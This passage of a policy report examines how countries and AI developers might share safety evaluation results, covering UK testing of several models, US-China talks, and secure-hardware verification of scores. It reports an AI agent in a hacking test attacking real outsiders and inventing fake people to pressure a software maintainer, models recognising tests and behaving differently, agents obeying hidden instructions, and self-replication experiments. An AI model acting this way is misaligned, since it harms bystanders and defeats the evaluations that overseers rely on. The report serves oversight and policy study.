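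The published findings identify the models only as A to F, so readers can learn how to test an agent but not which products raised concerns. Anonymity makes sharing easier because no developer is embarrassed and no member has to criticize another's industry, but it also removes most of the results' practical value to customers and competitors. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although most of the developers whose models the members would want to test are based there.

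The members completed their first joint guide to good testing practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute published its own advice on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, through the government department ISED. It recommends reporting the purpose, method, model version and uncertainty of each evaluation, but withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test, such as sets of questions on weapons or hacking and working ways around a model's safeguards.

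### The British report on Claude Mythos 5

In 2026 Britain published a much more awkward result that named an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities. In July, UK AISI was testing whether the model and six others could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which UK AISI can do as a trusted partner.

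On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they found that agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

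UK AISI disclosed all this a week later, on 4 August, including its own mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for watching the tests as they ran. In some runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the institute didn't blame only its prompts.

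According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic responded by calling for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents" and said it would investigate too. Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group could read versions without the sensitive details. They published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. UK AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, the independent American tester, for a third review.

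During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was attacking were simulated characters in the exercise. The British analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its notes with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

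With about four additions, Mythos 5 correctly answered more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which means finding excuses for what it was already doing. They looked for 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every invalid argument they found favored the maintainer being simulated.

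They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises, each with an outsider whom the model could attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
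| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The ranking is less reliable than it looks. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, so it might behave differently with real ones. The newer Claude models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which could have led them to behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether its successors improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. UK AISI says it can't confidently credit the training.

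This disagreement is useful to everyone else. A reader with only Anthropic's account might conclude that the company had fixed the problem, and a reader with only a score of 0% for Opus 5.5 would have no reason to doubt that score. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) presents the work as a source of lessons about how models behave on long unsupervised tasks. Those lessons matter to any developer whose customers leave an agent to work alone.

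The episode also bears on a fear Thurnherr raised, that companies would stop cooperating with an institute that shared their results too freely. By October, UK AISI had tested several newer Anthropic and OpenAI models with the hacking filters off and the models' full reasoning visible, so neither company had cut it off for publishing the August report. This is only one case, and an unusual one. GitHub, which hosts the attacked project, and some of the people involved already knew about the attack, so Anthropic could hardly have kept it quiet. An institute that found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, with no outside victims, would have a harder decision about whether to share the finding.

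### American and Chinese tests of each other's models

CAISI tests Chinese models without such cooperation, because the leading ones are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Its best-known report, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hidden instructions that diverted them from the user's task. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but weaker than the leading American models. By 2026 it had also compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

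DeepSeek's own assessment was more favorable. In its *Nature* article on the original R1, published about two weeks before the CAISI report, it rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher with the company's external filters switched on. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because CAISI tested a later version of R1 and compared it with newer American models, including GPT-5. People who download the model run it without DeepSeek's filters, so the CAISI test is a better measure of their risk than of the risk to users of DeepSeek's own app.

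Chinese researchers have tested American models too. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues at Fudan University asked two open-weight models, working as agents, to make separate running copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own evaluations for extreme risks. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results were similar to his company's. This is some evidence that testers in rival countries can independently reach similar results, at least when neither is trying to show that its own side is safer.

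Both countries' official testers disclose less about domestic models than these examples might suggest. In 2025, CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, tested nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, but did not name most of them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The United States has a group called TRAINS, which CAISI oversees, to test forthcoming models for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that the government had not disclosed which tests it would use or the details of its agreements with the companies.

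### Publishing a rival's faults

CAISI's DeepSeek report fits the definitions of open access and unilateral sharing, since anyone can read it and CAISI asked for nothing in return. DeepSeek's engineers could use it to make their next model harder to hijack. But the report also compares the models' prices and performance, and counts how often they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. When it came out, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The report was intended at least as much for customers choosing between DeepSeek and an American supplier as for DeepSeek's safety engineers.

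A competitive motive doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, and a developer can fix a fault no matter who points it out. The motive matters more for results that nobody publishes. If a government releases a report only when a rival's model does badly, readers of ten bad reports can't tell whether the rival's models are bad or the good reports were withheld. The Fudan study is easier to trust on this point because the Chinese model gave the more alarming result.

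Publication also usually comes after the model's release. The British researchers and Anthropic exchanged transcripts and argued about what the transcripts meant, which helped both sides understand the fault. DeepSeek had no part in the report on its model and could at best read about the faults after its customers had. A private warning from CAISI would be closer to what people usually mean by sharing safety results, but it would not help people who had already downloaded the model.

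The US and China don't have equal access to each other's models. CAISI can download China's leading models, but Chinese testers can download only American open-weight models such as Llama, and the most capable American models are closed. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The US government limited Mythos 5 to approved American users in the summer, yet UK AISI was testing it in late July with the model's filters off.

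The United States can produce many Chinese test results itself by downloading the models and testing them, so it has less reason to bargain for those results. China has more to learn from American results. But the United States can't use downloads to learn about Chinese models before release, or about problems their developers already know of.

### The official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the same mismatch but say that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.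 Official discussion of AI risks then stopped for nearly two years.

| Meeting | What officials announced | Anything public on evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | No |
| Biden and Xi, late 2024 | Humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | Only a mention of "best practices" |
| New York, September 2026 | The dialogue has begun, and the US has proposed a system for reporting incidents | No |
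| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails", according to President Trump | No |

The Beijing summit, on 13 to 15 May 2026, restarted the talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed a dialogue but gave no details of what it would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin.

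On 20 September Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries now had a dialogue, that the next meeting might be in two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that he did not explain how the system would work. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). That morning President Trump had written of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is".

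The notification system is the closest thing in the talks to an exchange of safety findings, but governments would use it to tell each other about incidents that had already happened, not to share test results. The two can overlap, because several of the summer's incidents began during evaluations. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot that acted outside the limits of their tests. If UK AISI's July incident had involved Chinese victims, a notice about it would have had to include at least the evaluation's conclusion.

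Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two countries to admit that both are vulnerable, but not to trust each other. He thought named contacts and agreed ways of classifying incidents could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the proposal leaves out the companies, which would often be the first to know of an incident.

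Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

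The United States and China have not publicly agreed to exchange evaluation results, or even the methods behind them. They have agreed to keep talking, and they may have an incident channel if China accepts the American proposal.

### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York meeting, three US government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation "groundless". It accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to an AP report carried by ABC News.

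China's other defence is that distillation is a standard technique, as its officials said in talks in July, according to a November 2026 Reuters report. They are right that developers everywhere distil models, often their own, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones. The American complaint is about large-scale copying that breaks those terms, so it could be accurate even if the technique is normal.

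The dispute matters for sharing test results because transcripts of a model at work can also be used for training. An American official who believes the accusation will probably object to sending China any transcripts, and may be suspicious of requests for anything more detailed than scores and summaries of method. The dispute did not stop the September talks, which is mildly encouraging, but officials had not yet agreed to hand anything over.

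### Arguments about what to exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to exchange methods and findings regularly. The exchange would cover only hacking, weapons (biological, chemical and nuclear), and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for these risks before a model's release and how they reduce them. Neither side would make concessions in return for the other's information, and chip controls, access to American models and China's policy of releasing open models would stay off the agenda. Their best argument is that a negotiation over any of those issues would probably fail and end the technical exchange too. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, also favours exchanging methods and risk findings.

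Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, has proposed exchanging much the same things, including methods of evaluating models, reports of safety incidents and the results of experts' attempts to break safeguards. But Cai's first principle is reciprocity. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, she wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined by itself. She also wants developing countries to have a say. Exchanges under Cai's proposal would probably stop if one side had little to offer for a year, whereas those under the Brookings proposal could continue. But reciprocity would be easier for a Chinese official to defend at home, and probably for an American official to defend before Congress.

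Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua, also prefers small steps. She considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, along with exercises in which the two countries work through the same imagined AI emergency, together or separately.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a Carnegie commentary, makes the most cautious of the proposals for cooperation, favouring limited sharing over common rules. In what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. Talks between them help modestly. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. If a technical exchange looked too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

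The 25-to-2 example makes the principle clear, but nobody can reliably measure either number before sharing a technique, and a technique that finds dangerous abilities may also help to build them. Singer would decide what to share partly by subject. Each side would discuss how to organize a team that attacks a model's safeguards, but would not reveal the prompts that extract sensitive information or the specialist knowledge of fields such as biology that goes into models. This would keep the conversation fairly safe, but it would also exclude much of what determines a test's quality, so neither side could be sure that the other's method works.

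Sheehan thinks talks also help each government judge how seriously the other takes a risk. An American official can't simply take a Chinese counterpart's word for it, but a few hours of technical discussion will often show whether the other side has worked on the problem. Without such contact, each government tends to assume the other is ignoring safety, which makes racing look more reasonable. The argument depends on expertise being hard to fake in front of experts, not on officials answering honestly.

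Melanie Hart, of the Atlantic Council, doubts that China uses such talks for more than gathering information. Her view is most convincing where one side would learn much more than the other. Technical research on frontier AI safety is newer in China, as Sheehan acknowledges, so American experts would probably explain more than they learned, and even their questions might reveal which dangers American developers had found. The Geneva meeting only partly supports her view. A government that wanted American testing secrets would have sent engineers, but China sent diplomats who asked about export controls. This suggests that China wanted concessions more than information, though that aim would not help safety talks much either.

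The Chinese complaint about export controls is also more than a bargaining position. In his September 2026 essay on restraint, Amodei called for cooperation with China but also for continued restrictions on the chips it needs to catch up. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". To Beijing, a request for safety results can look like a request to show how far behind China is, made by a country that intends to keep it there. Chinese institutions were also left out of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations an earlier version of Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. Many Chinese organizations presumably use software with the same flaws.

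American critics reply that China could take safety seriously regardless of chip controls. Sheehan and Singer both reject any deal that trades chips for safety. Sheehan argues that a government that tests its models only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, sees no conflict between tighter chip controls and safety talks, and wants both. He goes further than the others in hoping that the talks will lead to some constraints on China's AI development. Beijing suspects that this is more or less the purpose of the talks.

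Some of these disagreements are about values or tactics, but several turn on facts that better evidence could settle.

- **How much Chinese developers owe to distillation.** Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, detailed transcripts would be a considerable gift.
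- **Whether testers can share a useful method without sharing the ability it tests for.** Sheehan thinks they often can. The allied network's exercises support this for matters such as grading and software settings, but the members used public problems and did not exchange anything very dangerous.
- **Whether China would act on what it learned.** China already requires developers to register and test many models, although its early rules were mostly about controlling online information. CAICT's two high-risk ratings would be better evidence if it were known what happened to the models afterwards.
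- **Whether safety talks can stay separate from the dispute over chips.** They did not in Geneva. In September 2026 they went ahead while the controls remained in force, but loosening those controls was still one of Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg.

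## Transfer: which terms of the lunar arrangement could work for AI evaluations

Seven conditions were present in most cases where countries kept sharing lunar samples, but there are too few cases to show which ones mattered. Evaluation scores and method summaries meet more of these conditions than transcripts and elicitation methods do.

| Condition | Scores and summaries of method | Transcripts and elicitation methods | Reason |
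|---|---|---|---|
| Little military or commercial value | Met, with exceptions | Not met | A refusal rate is of little use to an army, but a working attack is |
| The giver keeps the key technology | Met | Partly met | A score does not show how to build a model, but transcripts can help train a copy |
| The giver keeps most of the material and can recall the rest | Not met | Not met | Nobody can recall a result that a competitor has read |
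| The giver's own people go first | Met | Met | Developers usually test their models before anyone else can |
| Others can check the results | Partly met | Partly met | A competitor can repeat a test only on a model it can use |
| Giving brings prestige | Partly met | Not met | Good scores make a developer look careful, but a working attack on its own model does not |
| Recipients can legally accept and have funding | Met | Partly met | Anyone can read a published score, but security rules and company terms restrict the rest |

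Premise 4 therefore holds for most scores and summaries of method, but not for transcripts or elicitation methods. Scores don't fully meet some of the conditions, and the most serious problem is that competitors can't check a score from an unreleased model.

Developers could make up for some of the missing conditions by choosing how they share test results. Four of the five arrangements considered here have a precedent in lunar sample sharing.

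| Arrangement | Lunar model | Nearest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A mixed team tests on the owner's premises | The 2021 dating study | US government scientists' tests of Anthropic's models |
| Time-limited access under contract | CNSA's loans | The OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests of 2025 |
| The owner publishes results and keeps the model | The published lead measurements | System cards |
| A matched exchange | China and Russia's swap of 1.5 grams each | The OpenAI and Anthropic loss curves |
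| A neutral body holds results from both sides | None, since the UN's sample is only for display | The Frontier Model Forum, which is not neutral |

### A mixed team on the owner's premises

The owner and the visiting testers first agree on a test and on what they may publish. The visitors then run the test on the owner's computers, leave the transcripts behind, and write the report with the owner's staff.

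The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the United States' nuclear weapons, and Anthropic already work this way. Since April 2024 the agency has tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. They also built a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, so Anthropic's competitors can use what came out of the secret work.

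An owner could cheat by showing the visitors a safer model than the one it plans to sell. The visitors could catch this by asking the released model the same questions, although an honest owner might also have changed the model before release. Visitors could also memorize useful prompts and try them in their own labs, and probably nobody would notice.

Even honest visitors pick up unpublished know-how by being present. In the 2021 study that know-how was about dating rocks, but in a hacking test it could help the visitors' country build better hacking tools, the problem Coe and Vaynman describe in arms inspections. The visit might also be illegal. Asia Society reports that in 2026 the US government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, and a similar order would prevent an American developer from giving a Chinese team access to the model. A mixed American and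 Chinese team is more plausible for a less sensitive subject, such as whether models already on sale follow their safety rules equally well in English and Mandarin.

### Time-limited access under contract

Most terms of CNSA's loan agreement have a counterpart for AI evaluations when the owner hosts the model. The contract would name the testers, state the purpose and set an end date. A log of every request would replace the video record of destructive tests, and a ban on training other models on the answers would replace the ban on commercial use. An American executive order of June 2026 already encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, though this access is voluntary and is for classified tests of the models' hacking ability.

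The borrower could break the contract by training its own model on the answers from the owner's model. The owner might notice thousands of similar requests, but a few hundred useful answers would probably leave no visible trace in the borrower's next model. The owner could also cheat by sending the testers' questions to a safer version of the model. If the model is already on sale, the testers can ask some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers.

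However, a borrower can't give back what it has learned. The Open University returns whatever is left of its 60 milligrams of soil to CNSA, but a tester keeps the model's answers when its access ends, so the end date limits only how much more it can learn. The end date also lets the owner stop an investigation that is going badly, especially if the owner can cancel early, as CNSA can. A fair contract would let testers whose access is cut off publish what they had already found.

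### Publishing results and keeping the model

A developer can publish its test results without a partner. It runs the tests, removes anything that would help an attacker, and releases the scores, the method and as much harmless raw data as it can.

A developer can cheat by publishing only its favorable test results, by making little effort to get past its own safeguards, or by reporting a false score. Competitors can catch some of this by testing the model once it is on sale, but they can't check scores from a version without safeguards.

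Publishing is also easy to stop. According to Asia Society, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government implemented the new executive order. The order's hacking benchmark is secret because the thresholds could reveal what American hackers and defenders can do. If other governments take the same view, the public may see many refusal rates but very few hacking scores.

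### Proving which test a developer ran

Researchers have been working on ways to prove, without revealing a model, that it got a particular score on a particular test. The obvious methods don't work between competitors. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a signed receipt is only a statement by the party that might be cheating, and a competitor can repeat the computation only if it has the model's parameters.

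One alternative relies on secure hardware. Some processors can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't look into. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other could use one:

1. The sealed area starts up, and the chip signs a statement of exactly which software it has loaded.
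2. The developer sends its model and the auditor sends the questions and scoring program, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
3. The sealed area computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and then runs the test.
4. It publishes the score and the fingerprints with the chip's signature, which anyone can check.

The auditor never sees the model, and the developer can't train the model to pass the tests because it never sees the questions. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a small version of Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in memory, and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests.

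| | Compressed model in the sealed area | Full model on an ordinary graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, in word fragments per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 word fragments | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The cost was about 48 times higher, mainly because the sealed area ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues think that suitable graphics chips could reduce the overhead to about five times. The signature covers only the compressed copy, which was less accurate and may behave differently from the model that customers use.

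The method also requires both sides to trust the chip's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to believe. But the developer would have to load its model onto each machine, and a security failure in any one of them could leak the model.

A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computation is correct, avoids this problem because anyone can check it without learning the secret inputs or trusting a chip. But according to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient known system takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a normal commercial setup takes to read the prompt. The proof also covers a simplified, whole-number version of the model, whose results can diverge from the real model's on long texts, so an honest company may be unable to prove a true result. *Making AI-Assisted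 Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers such proofs too computationally demanding for routine use with models of tens of billions of parameters.

Secure hardware is closer to being usable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that UK AISI has used it to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls secure outside evaluation "nearly solved in theory" for basic tests, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between countries. The security feature on Nvidia's H100 chips then worked on only one chip at a time, and the largest models need many. Newer chips may have removed that limit. No two rival countries appear to have tried the method on each other's models.

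A valid signature would not show that the test questions were good. It also would not show that the model behaved as it would outside a test, because a model can still recognize a test run in a sealed data centre.

### A matched exchange of refusal rates

Suppose an American developer and a Chinese one each have a model almost ready for release, and they agree to exchange refusal rates on a private test of dangerous chemistry questions.

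Each company writes 250 questions and publishes the fingerprint of its file so it can't replace the questions later. The companies agree on a grading program. They add some harmless chemistry questions, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score 100%. Then each model answers all the questions in a sealed area, which releases only the totals. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which hardware fixes both parties' private inputs before the computation and later confirms that the model used exactly those inputs.

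| Questions refused | The American company's 250 | The Chinese company's 250 | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 248 (99.2%) | 222 (88.8%) | 470 (94%) |
| Chinese model | 212 (84.8%) | 218 (87.2%) | 430 (86%) |

The American model seems to be 8 percentage points better overall, but it leads by 14.4 points on the American questions and by only 1.6 on the Chinese ones, and the smaller lead could be chance. The American company may have trained its model on its own questions before the exchange, or its trainers and question writers may worry about the same things.

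If the Chinese company's earlier models are open-weight, the American company could also have deliberately skewed the test by trying thousands of questions on them in private and keeping those the models didn't refuse. The Chinese company would have found it much harder to do the same, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. The fingerprints don't prevent this kind of selection, since they show only that nobody changed the questions afterwards.

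If the Chinese company publishes its model's parameters after the release, anyone can compute their fingerprint and confirm that this is the model that took the test. The American company's customers can't do that because its model is closed. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company also answer its customers from inside a sealed area, with proof attached to every reply that the tested model produced it. This would be expensive for a company with millions of users.

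Choosing the hardware is the hardest problem. The Chinese company could run its model on both American and Chinese chips, since it is about to publish the parameters anyway. The American company would be unlikely to load an unreleased model onto a Chinese chip, and the Chinese company might not trust a signature from an American one. The proof is therefore less convincing for the closed model, where it is needed more because outsiders can't run that model themselves.

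If the exchange works, the American company learns that 28 of the Chinese company's questions got past its model's refusals, but not which ones. It can examine its chemistry safeguards more closely, but it can't fix the specific faults. The Chinese company could send it those questions, but they would then be useless for future tests, so the Chinese company might reasonably expect something in return, such as the 38 American questions that its own model answered.

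The swap of loss curves between OpenAI and Anthropic was much simpler, because neither company asked for proof. It was also voluntary at each step. A binding exchange would end when one side had nothing to offer, or when it decided to punish the other over something else. Instead of trading, the American company can also easily wait a few weeks and download the Chinese model.

### A neutral body

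An organization independent of both companies could write the questions, which would deal with most of the doubts about the two halves of the test. It could also collect both companies' results. Each developer would send it signed scores before a release, and would be told if its model did much worse than the others or failed in a way that another developer had already fixed. The organization would not share the competitor's name or transcripts.

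A developer could cheat by leaving out its worst results. Secure hardware can show that a score is genuine, but not that the developer sent every score it had. Ding's idea of a confidential log of compulsory tests would expose gaps, provided that somebody had the power to require the tests. The body's staff could also leak results, and a leak would be hard to trace if several people had seen the same file.

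The WHO influenza network did this kind of work for decades, but Indonesia's withdrawal shows that contributors may leave if they think others are profiting from what they share. The Frontier Model Forum and the allied governments' testing network are closer in subject, but neither began with a Chinese member.

A body that held both sides' results would have a list of the weaknesses of the world's most capable AI systems, which intelligence agencies would want to obtain. Holding only scores would be safer, but the body could then give little help with fixing those weaknesses. It might also struggle to get anyone to act on a warning. Asia Society argues that in both the United States and China, the people who know how to test models have little authority, while the officials with authority can't evaluate the models. CAISI can't block a release, for instance, and Beijing has no body with clear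 authority to judge the risks of frontier models.

### Nuclear-weapon locks

Lunar samples are an imperfect precedent for safety cooperation because studying them doesn't make anyone safer. The American decision to share nuclear-weapon locks (permissive action links) with the Soviet Union is a closer precedent in this respect. The United States helped its main rival because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch could have killed Americans.

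RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares this success with two failures. American and Soviet specialists had dealt with each other before, which helped them cooperate on the locks. American specialists had no such history with their counterparts in China and Pakistan, and cooperation faltered even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. The lunar record fits this pattern, since Brad Jolliff had long worked with the Beijing laboratory before the 2021 study.

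In Pakistan's case, American officials also worried that the locks could raise the total risk, because a government with firmer control over its weapons might keep them closer to readiness. RAND compares this to giving someone seat belts and brakes that encourage them to drive faster. Similarly, an AI developer that learns how to make its agents more reliable may use them in power stations or weapons sooner.

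RAND adds that a test of hacking ability can also help train that ability into a model. Chinese researchers would probably discover most American methods themselves eventually, but RAND thinks a lead of a few months could still be valuable. It advises avoiding technical matters and discussing risk management and incident reporting, where the United States might have something to learn. At the time, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting.

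This advice is sensible for weapons-related tests but too broad for everything else. A refusal rate is technical, for example, but a competitor probably couldn't use one to train a better model. Sharing only harmless information also has a disadvantage, because the information that a suspicious rival can most easily check is often the most dangerous to share. Soviet engineers could examine an American lock design and judge for themselves whether it would work, and an AI developer can try a competitor's jailbreak on its own model. It can't test a bare score in this way.

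If earlier contact between experts matters, American and Chinese AI researchers have at least begun talking. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, counts 12 unofficial expert dialogues between China and the West, according to the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel.

### A channel for incidents

Governments could tell each other about serious accidents without exchanging test results. Five days after the New York meeting of September 2026, the United States and then China announced that they had agreed to set up a channel for this. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical. The American one refers to "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents".

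Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, links the agreement to a near miss that CNN reported two days before the meeting. In the spring, an AI chatbot had helped American military analysts produce a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to intercept the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Neither government has linked the channel to this case, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The case shows why speed might matter, although American officers probably would not have phoned Beijing about a ship they were about to board.

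The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work. Huxiu says they had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and that China objects to one side setting the threshold. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

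The most detailed design comes from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or suffers misuse or compromise, endangering people or property and requiring an urgent, large-scale response. A stolen model that spreads out of control would count, as would an AI system that attacked power grids in several countries. They propose these rules:

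- Notification is voluntary and commits neither side to anything further.
- The two sides send technical facts, and do not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.
- Civilian agencies run it. The State Department could do so with technical help from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry with help from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.
- Staff use it regularly when there is no emergency.
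- Attacks that are clearly the work of a government go through other channels.

The last three rules respond to the failures of earlier hotlines. Calls on the direct telephone link between the two countries' defence ministries need 48 hours' notice, and China did not take the American defence secretary's call during the spy balloon incident of 2023. Karson and Koh think a civilian channel would be less exposed to such quarrels, but admit that no channel would be immune. The rule against assigning blame is a way to avoid repeating the problems of a 2015 agreement, in which the two countries promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking to help their own companies. Kimmel calls that promise unenforceable, because neither country trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended.

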